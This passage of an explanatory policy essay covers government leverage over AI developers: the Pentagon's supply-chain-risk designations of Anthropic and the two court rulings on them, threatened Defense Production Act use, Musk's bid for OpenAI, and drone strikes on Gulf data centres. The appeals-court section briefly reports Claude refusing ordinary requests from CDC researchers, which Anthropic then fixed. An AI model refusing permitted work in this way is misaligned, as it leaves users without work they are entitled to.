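None of these four demands would give the government ownership of Claude. In *AI 2027*, officials plan to use the same Act to seize whole data centres. This would rely on a power to allocate facilities that presidents have barely used since the 1950s.

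Rozenshtein thought the threat alone could be enough, without a win in court. But Anthropic refused, and Hegseth used the designation instead. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had objected to the threat in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, arguing that Congress passed the Act for emergencies. The threat later hurt the government's case too because, as Lin observed, it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security only days before Hegseth declared the company a danger to it.

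### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. It won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. She ruled that Hegseth had broken that law and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's AI model and that Anthropic had no hidden way into installed copies, and argued only that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin noted that on 4 March, after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free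 to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one, on 25 September. It was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require bad intent. The majority relied on Claude's refusals of requests from researchers at a government agency and on Anthropic's statements that a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malice.

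The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. They happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude being used in an earlier operation that one of its executives had asked about.

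The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was retaliating against a critic, while the appeals court majority thought it was responding to a supplier that had refused a contract term. Both could be true. If refusing a term is enough to make a supplier a risk, the ruling affects many companies besides Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm would count as a risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection.

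Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely in this case because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

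As of late November, Lin's permanent injunction blocked the first designation, while the second still let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they need to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions in the dispute but lost its military business, and the Pentagon lost a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". Anthropic had gone public the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion, so losing the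 Pentagon's business had evidently not crippled it.

### Musk's offer for OpenAI

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and by then ran a competitor, xAI. The purchase would have given his group authority over OpenAI's models, staff and all future training, far more control than either government action against Anthropic could achieve.

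OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer within days, and its chairman said the company was not for sale. In an ordinary hostile takeover, a bidder who fails to persuade the directors can appeal to the shareholders, but a non-profit has none, so the bid depended on the board's consent. The directors of a non-profit also have a duty to its charitable mission, so a high price doesn't oblige them to sell.

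Musk may also have bid to complicate OpenAI's planned restructuring. The restructuring meant putting a value on the non-profit's interest in the business, and a large public offer, even if refused, made it harder to argue for a low valuation. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped the conversion to a for-profit company.

### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Armed force has damaged computers that companies could use for AI, but no known attack has captured a model. In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Amazon described damage to buildings, interrupted power, and water damage from firefighting.

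These were general cloud computing centres, and ordinary businesses lost service. Iran's Fars news agency reportedly linked the attack in Bahrain to the centres' support for enemy military and intelligence work. If so, the target was military computing in general, and AI was at most one part of it. In AI Futures' scenario, by contrast, Iran launches a drone strike on a data centre in the Emirates because of the AI running there.

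Still, the strikes are relevant to proposals to deter a race by threatening sabotage, because they suggest that a regional power with drones can disable a large commercial data centre, at least for a while. Doing so would not necessarily eliminate a model, since the owner can keep copies of the weights in other countries.

### What each method gives

| Method | What an outside group can gain | What it gained in the recorded case |
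|---|---|---|
| Export order | A veto over who uses the system | Both models offline, then new safeguards and early access to future models |
| Exclusion from contracts | Pressure on the developer to change its terms | No change to Anthropic's two restrictions |
| Defense Production Act | Priority, and possibly new terms of use | Nothing, since Hegseth only threatened to use it |
| Purchase | Ownership and lasting command | Nothing, since the board refused |
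| Military strike | Denial, until the owner restores service | Damage and outages, with no model known to be lost |

The export order took by far the least effort of these methods for what it achieved, since it required only one letter and Anthropic enforced it. But such an order works only against a company that the government can punish, and it can stop people from using a model but can't make the model do anything. Exclusion from contracts is weaker because a supplier with many other customers can refuse and do without the contracts.

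A veto can also give a government something closer to possession. Between 26 and 30 June, the only outside organisations using Mythos 5 were those the government had approved. If officials kept a powerful model for themselves and their chosen partners, they would have most of the benefits of capturing it, even with the weights still on the developer's servers.

### Protection or concentration of power

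The case for state command starts from accountability, because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Thayer (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential military AI cannot keep control over lawful uses of it. Soldiers need to know before an operation whether their equipment will work. Anthropic agrees with part of this. Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

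The argument depends heavily on the word "lawful". The executive branch interprets the law for itself until a court intervenes, and it may keep the relevant programmes secret. If AI allows kinds of surveillance that Congress never considered, a promise to obey existing law offers little protection. If AI also replaces the soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, a supplier's refusal becomes one of the few remaining checks.

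Anthropic's refusal was a weak check, however, because the military could go elsewhere. Rozenshtein notes that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. If one company's model were far ahead of all the others, its refusal would matter much more, but its executives would also have a dangerous amount of power, and moving all of that power to the president would not solve the problem.

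The two cases involve different kinds of state power. If the government can block a release, both it and the developer must agree before anyone can use the model, but if it can force a developer to drop its limits, only the government must agree. The power to block is therefore easier to justify as protection, provided that officials have to give reasons, meet a deadline and accept the same restriction on their own use. The order against Fable 5 met none of these conditions when issued, although the government lifted it fairly quickly.

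Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide which military uses of AI are acceptable. With a law in place, the Pentagon could reliably know before an operation which uses were allowed, and companies would not have to make a decision that nobody elected them to make. How well the law protected the public would depend on how well Congress wrote it, and a company could still decline to sell.
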